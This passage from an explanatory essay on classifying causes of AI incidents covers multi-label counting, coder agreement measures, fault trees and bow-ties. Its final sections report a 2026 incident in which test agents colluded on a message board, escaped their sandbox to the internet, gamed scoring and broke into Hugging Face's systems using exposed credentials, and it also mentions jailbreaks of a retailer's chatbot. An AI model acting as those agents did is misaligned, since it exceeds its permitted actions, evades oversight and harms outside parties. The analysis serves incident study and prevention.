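| One label each, misuse wins | 7 | 3 | 10 | How many involved misuse, and how many involved malfunction without it? |
| Every label counts in full | 7 | 6 | 13 | How many involved each cause? |
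| Each incident split equally among its labels | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 | How would ten units of effort divide if each incident got one unit and its causes shared it equally? |

The first row is the easiest to misread. The 7 counts every incident with misuse, but the 3 counts only half the incidents with malfunction, so malfunction looks less than half as common as misuse when it is nearly as common.

In the second row, misuse is present in 70 per cent of incidents and malfunction in 60 per cent. Someone making a pie chart may divide by the 13 labels instead, so that the shares add up to 100 per cent, and get 54 and 46 per cent. These are shares of labels rather than incidents, and are rarely useful.

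Split counts add up to the number of incidents, but they depend on how finely the scheme divides its categories, as the Shapley shares did. If the scheme replaced "malfunction" with two narrower types and all three mixed incidents showed both, misuse would get a third of each mixed incident and fall from 5.5 to 5. The full count for misuse would stay at 7. Full counts are therefore better for following one cause over the years while a scheme is still changing. But the two narrower types would overlap, so the total for malfunction would have to come from counting incidents, not from adding the two full counts.

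None of the three methods can show how many incidents would not have happened without misuse, because the labels are the same whether each mixed incident needed both causes or would have happened with either one. Ending misuse would prevent seven incidents in the first case, but only the four with no malfunction in the second.

Full counts also don't show which causes occurred together. With two categories, a reader can work out the overlap if every incident has a label. For example, if ten incidents yield totals of 7 and 6, then 7 + 6 − 10 = 3 incidents have both labels. This method doesn't work with three categories. If ten incidents yield totals of 5, 5 and 5, five of them may have two labels, or two may have all three and one may have two. A researcher can prevent this ambiguity by publishing a count for each combination of categories.

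### Six mechanisms in 200 incidents

The clearest use of full counting on AI incidents comes from CSET, the Georgetown centre whose harm categories the AIID also hosts. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) started with more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. She looked for repeated patterns in what happened between a system's deployment and the harm, and found six mechanisms.

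| Mechanism | What happens | Example from the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | someone builds the system to do harm | apps that make nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | a user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attacks on AI systems | a cyberattack changes what the system does | prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
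| AI failures | the system errs, malfunctions, degrades or shows bias | wrongful arrests after false face matches |
| Failures of human oversight | the people supervising the system fail to catch or overrule it | drivers who stop watching a partly automated car |
| Integration harm | a working system does damage because of where it is put | a scheduling tool that gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

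The first three are intentional and the last three unintentional. The original incidents were not a random selection, and the database had grown by more than half since that work began in 2023, so Hoffmann tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of them. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so AI failures probably contributed to between 38 and 51 per cent of the incidents in the database. This range is a less reliable estimate for AI harms in general because, as Hoffmann notes, the database overrepresents events that attract attention.

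The totals for the six mechanisms add up to more than 200 because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident. She gives three typical combinations: attackers break a system's safeguards in order to misuse it, a system performs badly and its supervisors don't notice, and a system designed for harm does more damage than its makers wanted.

Her example of failed oversight needs more than one label. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to sit an English test required for British visas. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, yet staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The staff failed as supervisors, but only because the software had flagged almost every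 recording, so a single label would leave out either the human failure or the software's.

In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one, because outsiders usually can't see which model an application uses. Unlike in compound harms, only one of the two labels can be correct under her definitions. In harm by design the developer intends the harm, and in misuse only the user does. Giving both labels would record one unknown fact as two causes. She instead charted the 48 separately from the confirmed cases, so a reader can treat the confirmed cases of misuse as a minimum and add the 48 for a maximum.

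The other caveat is that Hoffmann divides the mechanisms into intentional and unintentional, although she says intention is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in between. Outsiders rarely know how a company reached its decisions, so she treats cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. Her finding that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms depends partly on that rule. The 48 unclear cases do not affect the finding, since both possibilities are intentional.

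The retailer's leak would get at least two labels, attack and misuse, and probably a third for the model's failure to refuse. The excessive access would get none. The closest category seems to be integration harm, which Hoffmann describes as applying when a system works as intended and nobody is attacking or misusing it. On a strict reading, a badly chosen deployment context can count only when nothing else has gone wrong. The cut in testing and the rival's launch have no category. Allowing several labels helps only if the scheme has a category for each cause and the definitions let the categories overlap.

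*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) applies a similar approach to 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024, taken from AIAAIC, another public repository. Its coders could record several causes and several responsible parties for one incident. They also sorted the incidents by the stage at which the problem arose.

| Stage | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 29 | 14% |
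| Deployment | 62 | 31% |
| Application | 124 | 61% |
| Communication with users | 10 | 5% |

The four counts add up to 225, which is 23 more than the number of incidents, so some incidents belong to more than one stage. There are 23 of these if each belongs to exactly two stages, and fewer if any belong to three or more.

### Labels with a degree of confidence

Goals, Methods, and Failures, the AIID's scheme for technical causes, records uncertainty in its labels. Coders identify what the system was meant to do, how its makers built it, and which technical failures led to the harm. News reports nearly always give the system's goal, but identifying the technical failures usually requires expert guesswork.

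Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* illustrates this with a case in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" and Israeli police arrested him. The coder finds the system's goal, translation, in the reports, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, and considers what experts know about how such systems work and fail. The coder arrives at two causes for this incident, distributional bias and limited training data, and attaches a passage from the reports to each label, with an optional comment. There is no label for the decision to arrest someone because of a machine translation.

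Each label is also either "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known failure as one that almost certainly contributed to the incident and a potential failure as one that probably did. The first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor coded, about 12 per cent of the database at the time, had an average of 3.78 failure causes each. Across the whole scheme, 51 per cent of the labels were "potential".

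They give two main reasons for the number of labels. News reports lack technical detail, so coders list several candidate causes, and some failures do have several causes. For example, a system may be biased, and its lack of transparency may keep anyone from diagnosing or fixing the bias. The average of 3.78 therefore mixes compound harms with uncertainty about simple ones. The known labels are a better guide to how often technical causes combine, although they miss any combination that the reports don't mention.

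How one treats the potential labels can change the ranking of causes. In July 2026, the AIID's page listed the five most frequent failures of each kind.

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
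| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Distributional bias ranks fourth among the known failures. Including potential failures brings it to 64 incidents, assuming that no incident has the label twice, and moves it up to second place with no new information about any incident. Only generalization can then rank higher. Unsafe exposure, for instance, is missing from the list of potential failures, so it can have at most 15 more incidents, or 62 in all.

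The potential list also includes problems that outsiders find hard to establish. Three of its five entries are not on the known list. These are limited dataset, incomplete data attribute capture and underfitting (a model too simple or too little trained to learn the pattern). The first two concern training data, which companies seldom publish, so a low count of known data problems may only mean that few people have seen the data.

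Looking up similar incidents can lead coders to repeat earlier labels. If they learn from earlier translation incidents that bias is a common cause, they are more likely to label the next one as bias, and that label then influences the one after it. Pittaras and McGregor value these earlier labels because they supply information that the reports lack. But a label's count may rise partly because coders follow one another.

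### Two harm labels and one cause

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, an October 2026 study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives each incident two harm codes but only one primary failure mode, the one most directly involved in the harm. It maps harms to failure modes by counting how often a harm code and a failure code appear on the same incident.

Failures in how people and organisations deploy and govern AI are by far the largest family, with 779 incidents, compared with 297 for misuse, 196 for technical failure and 59 for the handling of private data. The most common single failure, with 398 incidents, is the violation of contextual norms, which means using a system in a way that breaks expectations about safety, consent or suitability for a child's age. It is also the most common primary failure among the 447 incidents of sexualization or sexual exploitation, with 138 incidents,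 compared with 100 for malicious use and 78 for breaches of regulation.

The researchers' conclusion that misuse controls alone would miss most of the sexual incidents doesn't follow from the last set of figures, because a single code shows only which failure the coders put first. In an incident they filed under contextual norms, someone may also have set out to make sexual images of a child, and a misuse control might have stopped them. Similarly, a faulty model may have contributed to any of the 779 deployment failures.

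The researchers know that their codes leave things out, and they describe three cases in detail to show what.

| Case | Primary failure, counted | Contributing failure, not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nude images of classmates in 2023 | malicious use | the app did not restrict images of identifiable minors |
| A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot | overreliance or misleading humanlike design | no route to crisis help, and an intimate style available to a minor |
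| A weapons detector near Baltimore took a student's bag of chips for a gun in 2025, and armed police handcuffed him | unreliable system | no person confirmed the alarm before police responded |

The missing confirmation in the last case looks like inadequate oversight, which the scheme includes as a failure mode but rarely records as the most direct failure. The three named modes in the deployment family account for 771 of its 779 incidents, which leaves at most eight for all the others, including oversight. Missing safeguards tend to contribute to a harm without being the last thing to go wrong before it, so they rarely appear in the data when only the most direct failure is recorded. Here, adding a second label would change the statistics more than any refinement of the first.

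### Agreement on sets of labels

Two coders independently labelled 150 of the child-related incidents before discussing them. Their agreement on failure modes was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha. The convention is to draw firm conclusions only above 0.80 and tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, so the researchers call their findings on failure modes provisional. The coders disagreed most about whether an incident violated contextual norms or breached regulation, and whether a use was improper or malicious.

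Some of those incidents may belong in both categories. A school can break a rule and a norm with one decision, and coders who must choose one label will then disagree about a case they understand in the same way. If they could give several labels, the disagreement might disappear, but agreement would be harder to measure because two sets of labels can partly match.

Suppose one coder labels an incident {misuse, malfunction} and another labels it {misuse}. Exact match counts only identical sets, so they score 0, the same as if they shared no labels. Jaccard overlap divides the number of labels both coders used by the number that at least one of them used, so they score 1/2.

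*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) introduced a third measure for work on language, where coders also had to choose between oversimplified schemes and distinctions that ordinary statistics couldn't handle. MASI multiplies the Jaccard overlap by a weight of 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Here {misuse, malfunction} contains {misuse}, so the score is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

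| First coder | Second coder | Exact match | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {misuse, malfunction} | {misuse, malfunction} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {misuse, malfunction} | {misuse} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| {misuse, malfunction} | {malfunction, deployment context} | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| {misuse} | {malfunction} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these weights, MASI penalizes a conflict more than an omission. A coder who leaves out a label that the other includes may only be more cautious, while two coders who each include a label that the other leaves out have probably understood the incident differently.

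These scores still need a correction for chance, which one can make by using them in the kappa formula in place of simple agreement. Suppose the first coder labels all ten invented incidents correctly, and the second makes mistakes only on the three mixed ones, where they notice just the misuse. Their labels then match fully on seven incidents and partly on three.

| Measure | Average score | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
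|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Jaccard | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| MASI | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The same two coders have a corrected agreement of 0.52, 0.62 or 0.69, depending on the measure. A journal that applied the 0.67 threshold to all three would accept only the Jaccard figure, 0.69. A study that reports agreement on sets of labels therefore has to name its measure, and researchers should choose it before they see the results.

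Calculating kappa separately for each label shows where the two coders disagree, which an average over the sets does not. They agree on whether misuse was present in every incident, so kappa for misuse is 1. They disagree about malfunction in three incidents, and kappa for malfunction is 0.44. The coders therefore need a better rule for recognising malfunction when a fraudster is also involved. Passonneau also argues that how much agreement is enough depends on how people will use the data. A regulator who only wants to count misuse could rely on these coders.

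### Death certificates as a precedent

Medical statisticians have long counted deaths both by a single underlying cause and by every cause recorded. A doctor who fills in a death certificate gives an underlying cause, the disease or injury that set off the events leading to death, and can list other conditions that contributed. Official statistics rank causes of death by underlying cause, so that each death is counted once. Other statistics count every certificate that mentions a condition. For example, an indicator from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts deaths in which diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, was the "underlying or contributing cause".

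The two counts can differ widely for diabetes. CDC's *Diabetes* lists it as the seventh leading cause of death in the United States in 2023, with 95,190 deaths. CBS News (2025), which reported a provisional count of 94,294 for 2024, notes that the statistics count diabetes separately when it was only a contributing factor, and that it is more common in that role. If so, over 190,000 death certificates a year would mention diabetes, more than twice the underlying-cause figure.

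Counts of doctors' visits also depend on whether only the primary diagnosis is included. The CDC counted 38.2 million visits to doctors' offices in 2019 with type 2 diabetes as the primary diagnosis, roughly 4 per cent of the approximately one billion visits Americans make each year. But some type of diabetes was on the patient's medical record in 14.2 per cent of visits. A health service planning how many diabetes specialists to train might use the primary-diagnosis figure, while one planning how many doctors need to know how diabetes affects other treatments would use the medical-record figure.

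An AI incident database could copy this arrangement by recording one main cause for each incident under a published rule and listing every contributing cause beside it. Counting only the main causes would give totals that add up to the number of incidents, while counting both fields would show how often haste or poor oversight played a part. This would add little work, because the coder already has to consider the other causes to choose the main one.

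The precedent also shows that adding a field for contributing causes does not ensure that people complete it. The CDC warns that diabetes appears on the certificates of only about 40 per cent of people who had it when they died. Some of the others may have died of unrelated causes, but the agency thinks that diabetes is probably underreported as a cause. Doctors' certifying habits also differ. *Diabetes Deaths and Death Rates per 100,000 Population*, a table by the health policy organisation KFF, gives age-adjusted rates of 47.6 for West Virginia and 17.9 for Vermont, counting only underlying causes. Most of that gap is probably real, but some of it could come from differences in which cause doctors record as the underlying one. If trained doctors with access to the body and the medical history often leave out a contributing disease, coders who work from news stories will leave out much more.

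### What a list of labels leaves out

A set of labels doesn't show how the causes are related. Hoffmann's account of driver-assistance crashes includes many in which the system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A coder could accurately label such a crash as both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. The same labels would apply to a crash in which an attentive driver saw the danger and reacted badly, even though that driver had a fair chance to prevent it. When the handover comes so late, the system's design makes that almost impossible. The labels also don't record which failure came first, which requires a causal chain.

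Researchers also cannot tell from labels whether causes interact, meaning that together they produce more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of 4,000 deployments, 100 harms occurred where fraudsters attempted jailbreaks and developers had rushed the testing. A coder who records every factor present gives all 100 both labels, although 20 of them needed only one of the two factors. Working out that number requires knowing how often harm occurs in deployments with one factor or neither, but an incident database includes only deployments where something went wrong. Two labels may often appear together because the causes reinforce each other, or simply because both are common.

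Allowing several labels also makes it easy for coders to add too many. Coders who must choose one category have to weigh the candidates, but they can add another label without comparing it with the rest. Suppose a coder wrongly adds malfunction to two of the four misuse-only incidents in the set of ten. The full count for malfunction rises from 6 to 8 and overtakes misuse, and the split count changes from 5.5 for misuse and 4.5 for malfunction to 4.5 and 5.5. The single-label count with misuse taking priority stays at 7 for misuse and 3 for malfunction, because the tie-break rule drops second causes whether they are real or wrongly added.

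Broad categories make this worse, since every incident has a deployment context. A stricter rule would require the coder to name a specific feature of the setting and explain why the harm would have been less likely without it. Goals, Methods, and Failures partly does this by asking for supporting text and a level of confidence. Even so, if "probably" means right six times in ten, then about a fifth of the labels in the first 41 incidents were wrong, assuming all the known labels were right.

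Missing labels do more damage, because they are mostly for decisions that reporters don't hear about, such as the retailer's cut in testing. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* states that causes inside companies and government bodies are absent or underrepresented in its data because those organisations disclose so little. One exception came from a whistleblower, who said that a self-driving company had put growth ahead of safety and kept its cars on the road despite knowing about their faults. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives an example that would be even harder to see from outside: faulty instructions to the people whose ratings a company uses to train its model.

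People with internal records can do better because they can identify causes that a newspaper would not hear about. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures in working AI services into four root causes, one of them operational failures. On a random check of 31 incidents, their kappa was 0.89, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1. The engineers gave each incident only one label, so their data don't show how causes combine.

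Better labels also can't make up for incidents that never reach a database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA warns against using reports to its voluntary aviation system, one of the models for AI incident reporting, to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that counts some incidents too often probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. That may be true, but a lower bound for each cause does not show which cause is more common. If a database captures nine in ten cases of misuse and one in ten cases of haste, haste could be several times as frequent as misuse and still appear less often in the database.

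A database should at least separate "no" from "unknown". In most multi-label schemes, an empty box can mean either that the coder ruled out a cause or that nobody checked for it. A coder with only the first news story about the retailer's leak would have to enter "unknown" for both the cut in testing and the rival's launch. A regulator could then see how many incidents are marked "unknown" before concluding that competitive pressure rarely leads to harm.

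## Causal chains

A causal chain is an ordered account of how each event or condition led to the next and finally to the harm. It supplies the order and dependence that a list of labels leaves out. Here is one for the retailer's leak:

| Step | Event or condition | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rival launches an agent | nothing inside the retailer |
| 2 | The retailer brings its launch forward by four weeks | step 1 |
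| 3 | The retailer cuts adversarial testing | step 2 |
| 4 | The agent has access to every customer's records | an engineer's choice, which full testing might have caught |
| 5 | A fraudster writes a jailbreak | the agent being in use |
| 6 | The model fails to refuse | step 5, and step 3 if full testing would have found the weakness |
| 7 | The data leak | steps 4 and 6 together |

The order in which causes occur can differ from how they depend on each other. If the engineer set the permissions before the rival launched anything, the excessive access came first but did not result from the race. Cases with identical labels can also differ in how their causes depend on each other. Suppose another retailer had the same kind of leak and also faced a rival's launch, but had cut its testing a year earlier to save money. Coders would label the two leaks identically, but a slower race would have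 helped only the first retailer, which hurried to compete.

### The chain of harm in incident data

CSET built a chain into its scheme for incident data. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four things before they count something as an AI harm:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company or the natural environment, that experienced
2. a harm, or a reasonable chance of one, that
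3. someone can link directly to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The third element requires a chain of harm, a "clear chain of events" from the system's behaviour to the harm. The AI system need not be the only cause, but its link in the chain must pass the but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently.

In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, since the train's AI functions played no part. They do count the 2018 Uber crash, because the car's model was slow to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian. The switched-off emergency brake was also part of the causal chain, but the model's late recognition is enough for the crash to qualify.

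The Delhi case also shows that imagining the system absent can give a different answer from imagining that it behaved differently. Without automation, the train might have had a driver who would have braked. Hoffmann and Frase evidently care about what the system did, not about whether an ordinary train would have been safer.

The retailer's leak easily qualifies as an AI harm under Hoffmann and Frase's definition, since the customers lost privacy, which would not have happened if the agent had refused. But Hoffmann and Frase deliberately don't define how the AI system must be involved. A coder can therefore confirm that a causal chain exists without recording its steps, and need not mention the cut in testing. The six mechanisms Hoffmann later described cover some of these steps, but they are labels and don't show the order in which the steps happened.

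### Fault trees

The table of seven steps is not really a chain, because the excessive access and the model's failure to refuse arise separately and meet only at the leak. Engineers have long drawn such cases as fault trees. A fault tree starts with the harm at the top and works down to the failures that could produce it. An AND gate means that everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one thing below it is enough. Here is a tree for the retailer, with invented probabilities for the first year after a launch:

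- The customer file leaks (OR)
  - The agent hands it over (AND)
    - a capable fraudster attempts a jailbreak: 0.5
    - the model has a weakness that lets the jailbreak work: 0.2
    - the agent has access to every customer's records: 0.1
  - An employee sells it: 0.002

A minimal cut set is a smallest set of failures that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: the three failures under the AND gate, and the employee's sale. These are Mackie's sufficient sets, and the tree is a diagram of his formula "(A and X) or Y".

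If the failures are independent, the probabilities under the AND gate multiply, giving 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. For the OR gate, one multiplies the chances that each route does *not* lead to a leak and subtracts the result from 1:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.012

So about 1.2 per cent of launches would lead to a leak within a year.

However, a retailer that shortens its testing is more likely to miss both the weakness and the excessive access. Suppose retailers shorten testing in a fifth of launches. In the table, the overall rate of each fault is the same as before, and the two faults are assumed to be independent for any given amount of testing.

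| | Full testing (80% of launches) | Shortened testing (20%) | All launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has the weakness | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Agent has excessive access | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Customer file leaks | 0.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% |

Neither fault has become more common, but the two now occur together in 4 per cent of launches instead of 2, which raises the chance of a leak from 1.2 to 2.2 per cent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Someone who knew only how often each fault occurs would underestimate the risk by nearly half, and an incident database that counts each cause separately provides only that information.

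### Bow-ties

The middle of a bow-tie diagram shows the moment when control is lost. The threats that could lead to it are on the left, and the possible consequences are on the right. Along each path the analyst draws barriers, which are measures meant to stop the threat or limit the damage. For the retailer, the middle event is that the agent obeys the fraudster.

| Barrier | Side | In the retailer case |
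|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing before launch | left, preventing the loss of control | cut short |
| The model's training to refuse | left | failed |
| Narrow access to records | right, limiting the damage | missing |
| An alarm for unusual numbers of lookups | right | missing, let us suppose |

The bow-tie diagram shows that narrower access would not have stopped the jailbreak but would have limited the loss to one record. The fault tree shows broad access and the jailbreak as two failures that were both needed for the leak. However, the bow-tie is poorly suited to calculating probabilities, and it does not by itself show that haste weakened several barriers at once. Analysts can show this by adding haste as an escalation factor, a condition that makes a barrier less reliable, to each barrier it affected.

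### Where to stop going back

Each cause of a harm has earlier causes. The retailer cut testing because of the new launch date, which it had set because of the rival. The rival may have hurried because of its investors, who may have been influenced by something they read. The method has no rule for where to stop tracing causes, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem in the field how to decide when a single AI incident begins and ends.

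One reason to stop tracing causes back is that confidence falls with each step. Four links connect the rival's launch to the leak: the launch changed the retailer's date, the new date led to less testing, less testing left the weakness in place, and the data leaked through the weakness. If an investigator is 80 per cent sure of each link and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 41 per cent sure of the whole chain. They could be right to report the cut in testing and leave out the rival, even if they suspect that the rival mattered.

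Investigators looking for a root cause may also stop at a particular cause because the organisation can correct it. But whoever sets the terms of an investigation can use the same reasoning to end it just before an embarrassing link. The investigator should therefore explain why the chain starts where it does, including whether the evidence ran out or somebody chose to stop.

### A pressure that is not an event

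Competitive pressure is hard to put into a causal chain because it doesn't happen at a single moment. A rival's launch happens on a particular day, but the fear of falling behind lasts for months and affects hiring, testing, permissions and how managers respond to warnings. A fault tree can't represent it, because the lowest boxes in the tree are events that either happen or don't.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophic risk and argues that they make one another worse: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks such as accidents and weak safety culture, and rogue AIs that escape human control. In one scenario, a race leads a company to cut spending on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and a malicious person gets hold of it. In another, a race and poor safety practices lead researchers to mistake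 general progress in capabilities for progress in safety. Development then speeds up, leaving less time to learn how to control the systems, and the race intensifies.

In both scenarios the race harms people only by leading to other causes of harm. But Hendrycks and his co-authors also list it as one of four sources, alongside the organisational failures it produces. Anyone who assigned each incident to just one of the four would have to choose between a cause and its effect.

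Later writers have treated races differently. The interim international report of 2024 kept cross-cutting risk factors separate from the risks themselves, which avoids the problem of fitting both into one set of categories. Under Shah and colleagues' test for structural risk, most harms that a race causes through a careless company are not structural. Neither group denies that haste leads to carelessness, but they differ over whether haste should have its own category.

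A more serious objection, which follows from Mackie's idea of a causal field, is that a race between firms cannot explain why one of them leaked data and another did not. The race may still have had an effect, because a cause can raise the risk for every firm without determining which one has the accident.

The tree can represent this pressure as a change in its probabilities. Suppose stronger competition raises the share of launches with shortened testing from 20 to 40 per cent. The chance of a leak then rises from 2.2 to 3.9 per cent. About 44 per cent of the leaks in the more competitive market would not have happened in the less competitive one, but nobody could tell which ones. Investigators may therefore have to compare many launches to find evidence that competitive pressure is a cause, even when they fully understand each leak.

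### Feedback

A race is also circular, since each company's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. A fault tree can't contain a loop, because a failure would then appear among its own causes. The usual solution is to unroll the loop in time, so that the retailer's decision in March affects the rival's in April, which affects the retailer's in May.

Suppose that whenever one company cuts its testing, the other cuts its own by half as much. The retailer starts by cutting four weeks. The rival cuts two, the retailer cuts one more, and so on, for a total of eight weeks. A causal chain that included only the retailer's first decision would miss half of the lost testing. If each company matched the other's cuts, they would continue until there was no testing left.

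Unrolling the loop into a sequence of steps keeps the dates right, but somebody still has to choose the first step, and each company will say the other started it. A loop diagram, with arrows running both ways, avoids that choice, but it shows only a tendency and leaves out what happened in any particular case.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from August 2026, reconstruct what happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out its investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

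The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs such tests in sealed-off environments, with some safeguards switched off so that the results reflect what the model can do. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

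| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents discover that they can leave notes for one another in a software service they share. Some also get onto the internet through it. An internal team notices both late in the month. |
| May and June | Cheating on tasks rises in training runs that contributed to the research model, and training rewards some of it. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking the test gain administrator control of the shared service. An alert goes off and responders trace it to the test, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
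| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings the service down. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the notes, and restarts the tests. |
| 8–10 July | Agents stuck on their tasks set up a new message board and get back onto the internet. They find login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. |
| 11–13 July | Agents use the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in. |
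| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it announces its involvement. |

About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period METR studied, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. According to METR, the people who built ExploitGym estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

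The agents kept the attack going because of a mistake in their reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got an answer. OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

The two accounts weigh the agents' motives somewhat differently. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. METR found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says this was the most common reason agents gave for joining.

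OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", naming impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. METR's account suggests that, unlike the failures in the first version of the fault tree, these conditions made one another more likely, so their combination was less rare than it looks. An impossible task drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat, and the search led them to the shared service, where they found the other agents. Training runs in which agents had already cheated and left each other notes also contributed to the research model.

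The message board also created a feedback loop. Agents joined because other agents were there, and the discoveries they posted gave newcomers a reason to stay. Training may have created another loop, because an agent that copied a hidden answer got a reward for it, which made copying more likely in later tests.

OpenAI also counts its own safeguards and responses among the contributing factors. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Preventing the break-in would also have required the team to stop the run, and when responders connected an alert with the test on 27 June, the run continued. Earlier monitoring might therefore have prevented the break-in only together with a rule about who must stop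 a run and when, which OpenAI says it is now making clearer.

The two investigations start their causal chains at different points, with OpenAI's going back to May. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all of the transcripts METR read date from 7 July or later. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company responded. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the root causes.

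METR's evidence has other limits. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read transcripts too long for people to review, and it could not rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions.

### A cyberattack that nobody ordered

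For Hugging Face this was a cyberattack, with stolen credentials and an intruder in its servers, but there was no human attacker. No one at OpenAI told the agents to break in, and the test instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness. It was therefore a malfunction rather than misuse, in the sense that the developer did not intend the behaviour, although it took a great deal of skill.

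Other schemes have trouble with it for different reasons:

| Scheme | Likely category | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | misalignment | some agents took requests from other agents as permission |
| MIT Causal Taxonomy | AI, intentional, before deployment | one of the two models was already public, and the victim was outside the test |
| Tie-break rules in *Whose Risks Count?* | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | the agents showed more capability than anyone expected |
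| Hoffmann and Frase | AI harm | none, but the scheme does not record the order of events |

The agents broke in on purpose to get better scores, so "intentional" fits in the MIT taxonomy's sense of the word. But a reader who saw that label in a table might imagine an AI system that wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

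Schemes that separate what happens before deployment from what happens after it assume that a system under test can't yet hurt outsiders. Here the weak safeguards were part of the test's design, and the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Weaknesses on Hugging Face's side were also necessary conditions for the harm, as an unlocked door can be for a theft, so the causal chain includes the victim.

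Commentators have picked out different causes from the same facts. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises incident response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. IANS's label fits the decisions of 27 June and early July, while alignment failure better describes what the agents did between those decisions and afterwards.

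### What is known about haste, and what people infer about racing

Neither August account lists competitive pressure as a cause, but this is only weak evidence that it wasn't one. METR had agreed to study only the agents, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

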